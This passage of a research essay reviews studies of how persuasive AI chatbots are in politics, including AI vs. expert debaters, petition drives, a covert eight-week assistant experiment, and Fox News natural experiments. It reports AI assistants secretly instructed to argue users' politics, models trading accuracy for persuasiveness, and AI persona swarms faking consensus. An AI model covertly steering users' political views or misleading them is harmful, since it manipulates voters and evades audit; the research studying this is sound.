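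The UK experiments also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat its August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers' curve predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

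The researchers also tried their own post-training, building a second model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's product from the previous year, and no company could switch it off. The method added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models.

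A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques that campaigners respect did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and shared experiences.

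Personalization added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions trained them on age, gender, party and other details. In these experiments, a chatbot that knew nothing about the voter was nearly as persuasive as one with personal details, although fears about AI in elections often center on it telling each voter a different story, as in David Altman's imagined referendum.

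### More claims and less accuracy

The best explanation the researchers found for these differences was *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions tested, and 75% among models with commercial post-training.

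When the models made more claims, a smaller share of them were accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the 466,769 claims accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o, which was much more persuasive than the older one, was also about 13 percentage points less accurate.

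Falsehood does not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it said more false things but persuaded people no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model pressed for more facts probably runs short of good ones. If so, a rule against lying would make a campaign's chatbot less persuasive by a smaller amount than one might expect, and the chatbot could still mislead people with true statements.

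The researchers estimated that combining the best model, prompt, post-training and personalization would produce an effect of about 16 points overall and 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. Such a system would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the study.

### Persuading voters about candidates

The UK experiments tested persuasion about policies, but in most elections people vote for candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a 100-point scale, talked with an AI that argued for one of them, and then rated their preference again.

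| Election | Participants | Gap between the two AIs' audiences (points) | Gap when the AIs avoided facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

Each gap compares people who talked with an AI arguing for one candidate with people who talked with an AI arguing for the other, so it combines the shifts toward each candidate. In Poland, for example, the AI arguing for Karol Nawrocki moved people about 5 points toward him. The last column suggests that information accounts for much of the effect, although an AI that has to avoid facts may also argue worse in other ways.

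In the United States, Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris AI moved almost 4 points toward her, and Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump AI moved a little over 2 points toward him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Party loyalty may have limited the effect there. Americans were also 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after talking with the pro-Harris AI than after talking with the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the corresponding difference for Mark Carney was 8 percentage points.

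A smaller experiment tested AI persuasion on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked with an AI arguing for the measure ended up 15 points more favorable than strong opponents in a control group. Only 99 strong opponents took part, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Strong supporters who heard the case against the measure ended up only about 6 points less favorable than their control group. Among people without strong views, those who talked with the "yes" AI ended up 23 points more favorable than those who talked with the "no" AI. This last gap matters because voters have often hardly considered the issues that ballot measures cover.

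More than a month later, slightly over a third of the shift in Americans' candidate preferences remained. The estimate would fall to about a quarter if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original view. In the UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai worried that differences in what the models "know" can produce more inaccuracies for one side than the other, even when researchers tell the models to be truthful. A company could therefore give both candidates' chatbots identical instructions and still not treat the candidates equally.

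### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with human experts arguing the same case to the same kind of listener, which none of the studies above did. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They did not tell listeners whether they were talking with a person or a machine.

The AI competed against skilled human persuaders. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a tournament to persuade strangers. Another group was debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI also faced professional canvassers, who had typically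 held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on listeners (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. The researchers made 318 of these estimates, counting debaters twice if they returned after coaching. AI also led on all ten issues. Its lead was larger among listeners who started out opposed, which helps explain why it won over nearly half of them, far more than any human group did.

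In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude raised it by about 21p.

The contest was fair in most respects, but its conditions favored the AI. Everybody typed, the participants were strangers, and nobody could paste in prepared text, though a real campaign worker would. A brother who follows politics might persuade his sister better than a champion debater would, because she already trusts him.

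In September 2026 the researchers again questioned 2,782 listeners from the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A campaign with a persuasive chatbot would therefore want to use it just before polling day, when voters have the least time to check its claims.

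### Why the experts lost

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began in under a second. The researchers tried to close this gap by making changes for both the debaters and the AI.

They invited debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions, and 43 returned. A coaching tool let them practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, whereas the 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

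The other approach was to limit the AI to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages. With these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Listeners rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned correspondingly less, but found it more like a human. The number of claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

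This suggests that AI beat the experts mainly by saying more in the same time, with little sign that it understood people better or was more skilled at rhetoric. If that is right, AI's advantage may shrink in spoken conversation, which this contest did not test, because listeners can take in speech only so fast.

But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The coached debaters' 54% increase was only about 1.6 extra claims, which implies a total of four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive, so the debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive on average. The restriction also reduced both the AI's word count and its speed, so the result does not show which mattered more.

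Listeners were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with opinion change. This suggests that voters may fail Estlund's test, which is whether they can tell when a source is wrong. However, the finding concerns false claims within an argument, and people might be better at rejecting a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues found some sign of this in experiments on conspiracy theories.

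### Persuading people to act

A changed opinion helps a candidate only if the person votes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

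The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight strategies in the second it was 0.18. With so few data points, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, adding 16 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21, and a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies added 24.

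Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in the United States, where Harris and Trump supporters said they were 2 to 3 points more likely to vote after talking with an AI that favored their own candidate. An AI that mobilized one side's supporters without changing anyone's mind could change an election result, even though every vote still expressed the voter's own judgment. This would be a bigger concern for someone who objects to unequal power over voters than for someone who worries about manipulation.

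These effects may not carry over to voting, because signing a petition takes a minute and voting can mean queuing for an hour.

### Which models persuade best

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. They measured the share of participants who supported a policy, so their figures are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. In the first experiment, conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, AI moved 14% of participants and a video about 6%. The video figure comes from an earlier study because a fault left the screen blank in this one. The conversations lasted several minutes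 and the videos at most one, so the comparison reflects the difference in format more than the quality of the arguments.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had newer models argue with people who disagreed with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 19% of participants, GPT-5 16%, Gemini 3 15% and Grok 4 12%. The margins of error on these overall figures overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. Claude had also come first, and Grok generally last, in the earlier experiment. Such rankings can mislead if some models refuse to argue a case, and *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers have no common way of handling refusals, but the models here almost never refused.

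These experiments also give mixed evidence on whether supplying more information makes AI more persuasive. Telling models to supply facts and evidence had worked well in the UK, but when Chen and colleagues used the same instruction, it made no difference overall. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. The models did cite more evidence when told to, but in the transcripts, the use of sources and numbers was not associated with opinion change. Urging people to do something, such as sign a petition, was strongly associated with it. The opinion change may have led to the urging, since a chatbot could save such requests for people who are already being persuaded.

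The experiment that slowed the AI down is better evidence about what gave it an edge over humans, because the researchers deliberately changed the amount of information. Chen and colleagues give good reason to doubt that asking any model for more facts will make it more persuasive.

### Whether there is a ceiling

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) tested single written messages from 24 models on US adults and predicted that the gains from using larger models might soon reach a limit. This prediction is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned only such messages, and conversations later proved much more persuasive.

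Returns to model size still diminish in conversation. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, the second gain takes ten times as much computing as the first. Post-training has increased persuasiveness with less computing, but nobody knows how much further it can go. The most persuasive GPT-4o of spring 2025 moved people by almost 12 points, and the models that beat the debaters over the following year moved them by about 13. Because the two studies used different issues and questions, the small difference may not mean that progress has slowed. The newest models in the contest with experts, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also now have successors.

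The listener's time also limits how much an AI can gain by adding more claims. In the contest with experts, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes an average adult about eight minutes to read. Going from 12 claims to 37 had gained it about 4 points. If the pattern held, tripling the number again might gain it another 4, but the listener would have to read for nearly 25 minutes. To persuade more without taking more time, an AI would have to find the few claims that matter most to each person, and the weak results for personalization suggest that the models tested so far were not good at this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), everyday conditions lowered the effect much further, to about a tenth of that of an open conversation.

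*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom saw a short warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the warning, people moved about 8 points toward the AI's position. The warning cut that change roughly in half, and telling people which side the AI would take gave no detectable extra protection. This suggests that people can resist present systems, although the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them and still moved. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If it only made them discount everything a chatbot says, it would protect them from a dishonest campaign but also make them less likely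 to accept a correction.

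## How much AI persuasion reaches voters in ordinary life

Researchers paid nearly everyone in these experiments to discuss a political question with a chatbot. In ordinary life, voters can ignore the chatbot or use it for something else. A chatbot that persuades almost half of the people who oppose the position it argues for in a study could therefore have little effect on an election, because few such people would ever have that conversation.

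Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, following John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person has to receive a message and then accept it. The paid experiments made sure that people received the message and measured how many accepted it.

### The skeptics' case

In *Don't panic yet* (July 2025), Simon and Altay reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024 and concluded that AI had mattered far less than forecasters had warned. They consider getting people's attention the main obstacle. AI makes a message cheaper to write, but a campaign still has to pay to put it in front of people, where it competes with entertainment, news and other advertising. They also argue that producing more false stories does not create more readers, because people who want them can already find plenty.

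Campaigns were also slow to use AI. Simon and Altay cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the US Democrats, which found that most campaign teams in 2024 used AI for routine tasks such as drafting emails, partly because staff did not know how to do more with it.

Simon and Altay also doubt that people will adopt the politics of an AI companion they have grown close to. They compare it with marriage, where people tend to choose partners who already share their views, and there is little evidence that couples change each other's views by arguing. The comparison is only somewhat reassuring, because couples who agree from the start have little to argue about, and few spouses spend years trying to change each other's vote.

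Some of this evidence is already dated. In the cited surveys, only about 7% of people used generative AI for news, and that figure was expected to rise. The point about paid participants has held up better. Simon repeats it in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, and also worries that people may stop trusting elections because they believe politicians are using AI to meddle in them, even if this hardly happens. A government could then lose some of its perceived right to rule even if chatbots hadn't changed any votes.

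### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A more careful company could have its chatbot raise a subject only when it fit the conversation. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026).

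The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and image features, and ran it on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For 1,422 people, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, which means regular cash payments to everyone with no conditions. Another 1,106 used the assistant without that instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

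The secret instruction was fairly mild. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the assistant was to add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to many everyday topics.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
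| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change on a yes-or-no item about paying every adult $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny compared with how much people's answers vary. The overall covert effect was only just large enough to distinguish from zero. The one-point change on the yes-or-no item was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

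### Why the effect was so small

This is partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert assistant had encountered basic income. The researchers then gave everyone a daily economics story and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled the share. Even so, 40% never encountered the topic, and the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Other political subjects would have offered fewer openings, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

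But reach explains only part of the gap. The secret instruction increased the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by about 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 standard deviations on the people reached. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect across everyone would have been about 0.18 standard deviations. Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and weaker arguments cut it by another factor of five.

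The arguments were weak partly because they were short. A covert conversation contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People may also have forgotten the arguments. Among participants who had talked about a relevant topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the figure for the whole group. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly choose who talked about money that day.

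More exposure to persuasion did not seem to change people's views more. The researchers used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings the assistant would get to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla suggest that a passing remark influences people much less than a sustained argument, so a second remark adds little. However, their experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for a study of this size to detect reliably.

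Secrecy itself does not seem to explain the small effect on basic income attitudes, since a hidden agenda can evidently work when people spend time on the subject. In a pilot with the same participants, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which covertly argued to half of them that social media was good for mental health. That moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the basic income effect, although the difference was undetectable nine weeks after the instruction ended. The models could also argue persuasively about basic income. When other participants discussed it with them openly in a separate test, DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

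### What a more determined company could do

Users with the covert assistant partly noticed the persuasion. They rated their assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them than other users rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that a company would lose customers by persuading users covertly. The evidence for this is thin, because the differences were each between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale and trust in the assistant did not fall. These users also sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment is a poor guide to whether customers would leave.

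Outside auditors might be a better deterrent, since covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. They could send the same questions every week and check whether the answers become more political. But an auditor posing as a new user might miss a chatbot that, like the one in this experiment, argues only with people whose views it knows.

The three researchers list several reasons why a company might persuade people more effectively than they did. They gave the models a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train them to persuade, though such training can make models considerably more persuasive. Their participants had used the assistant for only a month beforehand and knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion. The study also covered a single issue, while a company could tilt its answers across many at once, though that would give auditors more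 to find.

Other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The payments and suggested topics created extra chances to persuade people, and most voters hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income. The researchers expect the effect to be even smaller in a prominent election. They also canceled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

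I don't think the result shows the most an assistant's owner could achieve, but it is strong evidence that one hidden instruction could not swing a national election.

### What it costs to reach a voter

A campaign that does not own a popular assistant has to pay to start each conversation. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues account for this in their framework for judging how much persuasive chatbots threaten democracies, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026. They compare methods by the cost per persuaded voter, which depends on the price of getting people's attention and the share of those people who then change their minds. If it costs $5 to get a person to talk to a chatbot and one in ten changes her mind, each persuaded voter costs $50. An ad that costs five cents per viewer but persuades one in 2,000 costs $100 per persuaded voter.

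In a 2025 preprint, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for traditional campaign methods. But they also wrote, in a passage that Simon and Altay quote, that it was "currently much easier to scale traditional campaign persuasion methods". Chatbots can only persuade people who are willing to discuss politics with them, and a campaign can't buy a million more of those people the way it can quickly buy a million more ad views.

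These costs limit parties and donors more than they limit AI companies. The owner of a widely used assistant already has an audience and pays nothing extra to reach it. Even a very small effect per user is therefore worth monitoring for anyone who worries about unequal power over voters.

### Voters who ask for advice

Some voters give AI assistants an opening to persuade them by asking about the election, but few do so for most of the year. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Free Systems, found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20%.

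Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives similar figures for one week in late September. Of 250,000 conversations, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or roughly 25, users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cited these numbers as evidence that opportunities for persuasion are rare.

On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. But people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get little news coverage.

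The timing and the subjects both favor a persuader. A shift in opinion that fades within months can still decide a vote cast the same afternoon, and people who know little about a ballot measure have few reasons of their own to weigh against a chatbot's. People also give more attention to an answer when they have asked for help than they would to a passing remark about basic income. However, Claude's users may differ from voters in general, and a chatbot has little chance to persuade someone who asks about polling hours.

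The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat named Taylor who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced. Taylor had stated her goal and asked how to achieve it, so the advice may have made her vote a better expression of her judgment. But if Claude had recommended Bass because the company behind it preferred her, Taylor would have had trouble telling.

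In *Use AI This Election*, a blogger at Astral Codex Ten recommends that people who would otherwise not research local races ask an AI about them. He described his politics to Claude and asked about each contest on his California ballot. Without a chatbot's advice, people who don't research these races might guess or leave them blank, which is some reason to welcome the advice even if it is slightly biased.

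Campaigns can try to influence such advice without the AI company's help by publishing material for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice marketers call generative engine optimization. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think biased sources could have larger effects than the ones they measured.

### Campaign texts and simulated crowds

Campaigns can also start the conversation. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reported in July that companies were training bots to sound like candidates and text with thousands of voters at once. Aaron Sheeks, who heads one such company, Akillion, said many of his clients were running for office and that his bots could answer questions about police reform or taxes. The bots also record what each voter wants, which campaigns use to plan later messages. Some people in the texting business told NPR that political texts are a limited and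 annoying tool that AI will not improve.

Voters may dislike these bots even when they reply to them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a campaign's plan to contact them about an issue they cared about. The plans varied in whether a human or a chatbot would do the talking and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. People in both countries found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and they trusted the organization behind it less. Openly trying to persuade people, rather than inform them, had similar effects. However, using a chatbot did not clearly reduce people's stated willingness to take part. The participants also knew when they were judging a chatbot, whereas a voter who thinks she is texting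 with a volunteer has no reason to object.

AI systems could reach voters without holding a conversation with them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that one operator could run many AI personas that join online communities, coordinate their posts and create the appearance of widespread agreement. A woman reading her neighborhood's discussion group might see twenty apparent neighbors complain about the housing plan and conclude that everyone nearby opposes it. No single post would have to persuade her, because she would be reacting to a false picture of what other people think.

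Simon and Altay are skeptical of such schemes because most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, and because platforms often detect and publicize large influence operations. The first reason is stronger, since the record of detected operations omits any that went undetected. Still, the warning about personas describes what AI makes possible, which is much weaker evidence about votes than a field experiment would be.

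### What helps people resist

Warnings can reduce AI persuasion, as Orchinik and Rand's short notice did. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a more partisan warning. They had Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its effect by more than a quarter. People who got the warning argued back more and were less receptive.

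In this case the warning protected a false belief. A politician who tells supporters that every chatbot is against them could make it harder for a dishonest company to manipulate them, but the same distrust could keep an honest company from informing them. Dahl's standard requires that citizens have a real opportunity to test what they hear, and general distrust does not give them one. A warning would help more if it told people which claims to check and they could check them somewhere independent of the company behind the chatbot.

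## What propaganda on radio and television has done to votes

Economists and political scientists have compared real election results in places that biased radio or television broadcasts reached with results in places they did not. Governments and media owners have used these broadcasts to influence millions of voters at once. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for a widely used, biased AI assistant.

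Surveys of audiences are poor evidence of how broadcasts affect votes. In 2000, 37.5% of Americans who had watched Fox News in the past week called themselves Republicans, against 26.2% of those who had not. Fox may have turned some viewers into Republicans, or Republicans may have preferred Fox. Following the same voters through a campaign helps a little, and famous surveys that did so in the 1940s and 1950s found that very few people changed sides. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) recounts that for decades afterwards researchers believed mass communication had "minimal effects". But nearly everyone hears something of a national campaign, so these surveys had no comparable group of people who had missed it.

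A *natural experiment* uses an accident of history or geography in place of random assignment. If a hill blocks a television signal from one village but not from the next, and the villages are otherwise alike, a difference in how they vote is probably due to television. Natural experiments are the best available evidence on real elections because they measure votes instead of survey answers, and because people watch at home by choice, for months or years, while rival parties campaign as usual. But the signal isn't assigned at random, so researchers have to show that the places with and without it were alike to begin with.

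### How to measure persuasion by its audience

A channel that shifts the vote by one percentage point might have a huge audience that mostly ignores it or a small one that it influences strongly. The *persuasion rate* distinguishes the two. It is the share of people who change their behavior because of a message, among those who received it and were not already convinced:

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

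Here *f* is the persuasion rate, *y* is the share of people who act as the message urges, *e* is the share exposed to the message, and *y0* is the share who would have acted that way without the message. T denotes the places that got the channel, and C denotes those that did not.

The formula follows from assuming that, in any place, the people who vote as urged are those who would have done so anyway plus a fraction *f* of the others who received the message, so y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the equation for places without the channel from the equation for places with it, and solving for *f*, gives the formula.

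Suppose a party wins 51% of the vote in towns where 20% of people watch a channel, and 50% in similar towns where nobody can watch it. Of every 20 viewers, 10 would have voted for the party anyway. The channel persuades one of the other 10, so its persuasion rate is 10%.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow give an example in which the same one-point shift implies a much higher rate. Mailers urging people to vote raise turnout by one point, but only 10% of people receive one, and 80% of them would have voted anyway. The mailers could therefore persuade only two people in every hundred, and they persuaded one of them, a rate of 50%.

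The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of the audience. It also assumes that the message persuades everyone at the same rate and drives nobody away, which is often false.

### Fox News in American towns

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was on cable in about 20% of American towns. Most towns had a single cable company, with room for a limited number of channels. Companies signed with Fox at different times, so a town's access depended partly on which company served it. AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign, offered Fox in 32.5% of the towns it served. Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%.

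DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns with and without Fox News. The share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel. Since only about 35% of households could get it, they estimated the national effect at 0.15 to 0.2 points, or roughly 200,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so even a much smaller effect could have decided the election. But Fox did not have a decisive persuasive advantage, because it could not have chosen the winner if the race had been less close.

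DellaVigna and Kaplan checked whether Fox had entered towns that were already turning conservative. They found that towns that had Fox in 2000 had not moved toward the Republicans between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996, before the channel could have influenced anyone.

Using better records, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox actually had it. The corrected estimate was smaller, at 0.26 to 0.36 points, even though mislabeling places at random would normally hide part of an effect. An early draft of DellaVigna and Kaplan's study had found no effect at all. The estimate is evidently sensitive to how researchers handle the data, but a small effect remained after the correction.

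DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers who were not already Republicans. The range is wide mainly because they had two measures of the audience. About 17% of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, but in a smaller group who kept diaries, only 3.5% recorded watching it for a full half hour. The persuasion rate is 3% to 8% if the audience includes everyone who remembered watching, and 11% to 28% if it includes only the half-hour viewers.

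Some of the extra Republican votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed home. Turnout rose in towns with Fox, particularly in Democratic-leaning districts. The Republican vote for the Senate also rose, by 0.7 points, although Fox barely covered most of those races. In New York, where Fox covered Hillary Clinton's campaign heavily, the effect was not significantly larger. Fox seems to have changed viewers' general outlook more than their opinion of particular candidates. If an AI assistant worked the same way, an auditor who checked only what it told people about the candidates would miss most of its influence.

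### What a lower channel number did

By 2008 almost every cable company carried Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead compared places where it had different channel numbers. People flicking through channels are more likely to stop at number 25 than at number 65, and cable companies often gave a new channel whatever number was free when they agreed to carry it.

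People watched Fox more where it had a lower channel number. A typical difference in position (one standard deviation) added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week and raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 points among the people whose viewing it affected. The 2.5 minutes is an average, so it could come from one person in fifty watching about two more hours a week and the rest watching no more. The corresponding estimate for MSNBC, a rival channel that later moved to the left, was close to zero but very uncertain.

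Cable companies might have put Fox near the front of the lineup in places where people already liked it. Satellite customers in the same places offer a good check, because they all see a single national channel list. Fox's position on local cable did not predict how much satellite customers watched it, or how the area had voted in 1996.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose channels that suit their views, and the channels gradually change those views. They used it to estimate how many percentage points the Republicans would have lost if Fox had not been on cable:

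| Election | Estimated Republican loss without Fox News (points) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 |
| 2004 | 3.59 |
| 2008 | 6.34 |

If the 2004 figure is right, Bush would have lost the popular vote without Fox, since he led John Kerry by about 2.5 points. The effect grew because more people watched Fox and it became more conservative. But differences in Fox's channel position change viewing by a few minutes a week, and the model extrapolates from those minutes to an America without Fox. The figures for 2004 and 2008 are therefore much less certain than the comparison between channel positions.

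Two other results from the model are relevant to the fear of unequal power over voters. Fox was considerably more conservative than would have maximized its audience. This is consistent with an owner giving up some viewers for influence, though other motives are possible. The cable news channels could also influence elections substantially more if fewer owners controlled them.

### When almost every channel is on one side

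In 2000, an American voter who disliked Fox could watch CNN or any of the big networks. Russians had less choice before the parliamentary election of December 1999. All the major television networks supported the government's party, Unity, except NTV, a private channel that about three-quarters of the population could receive.

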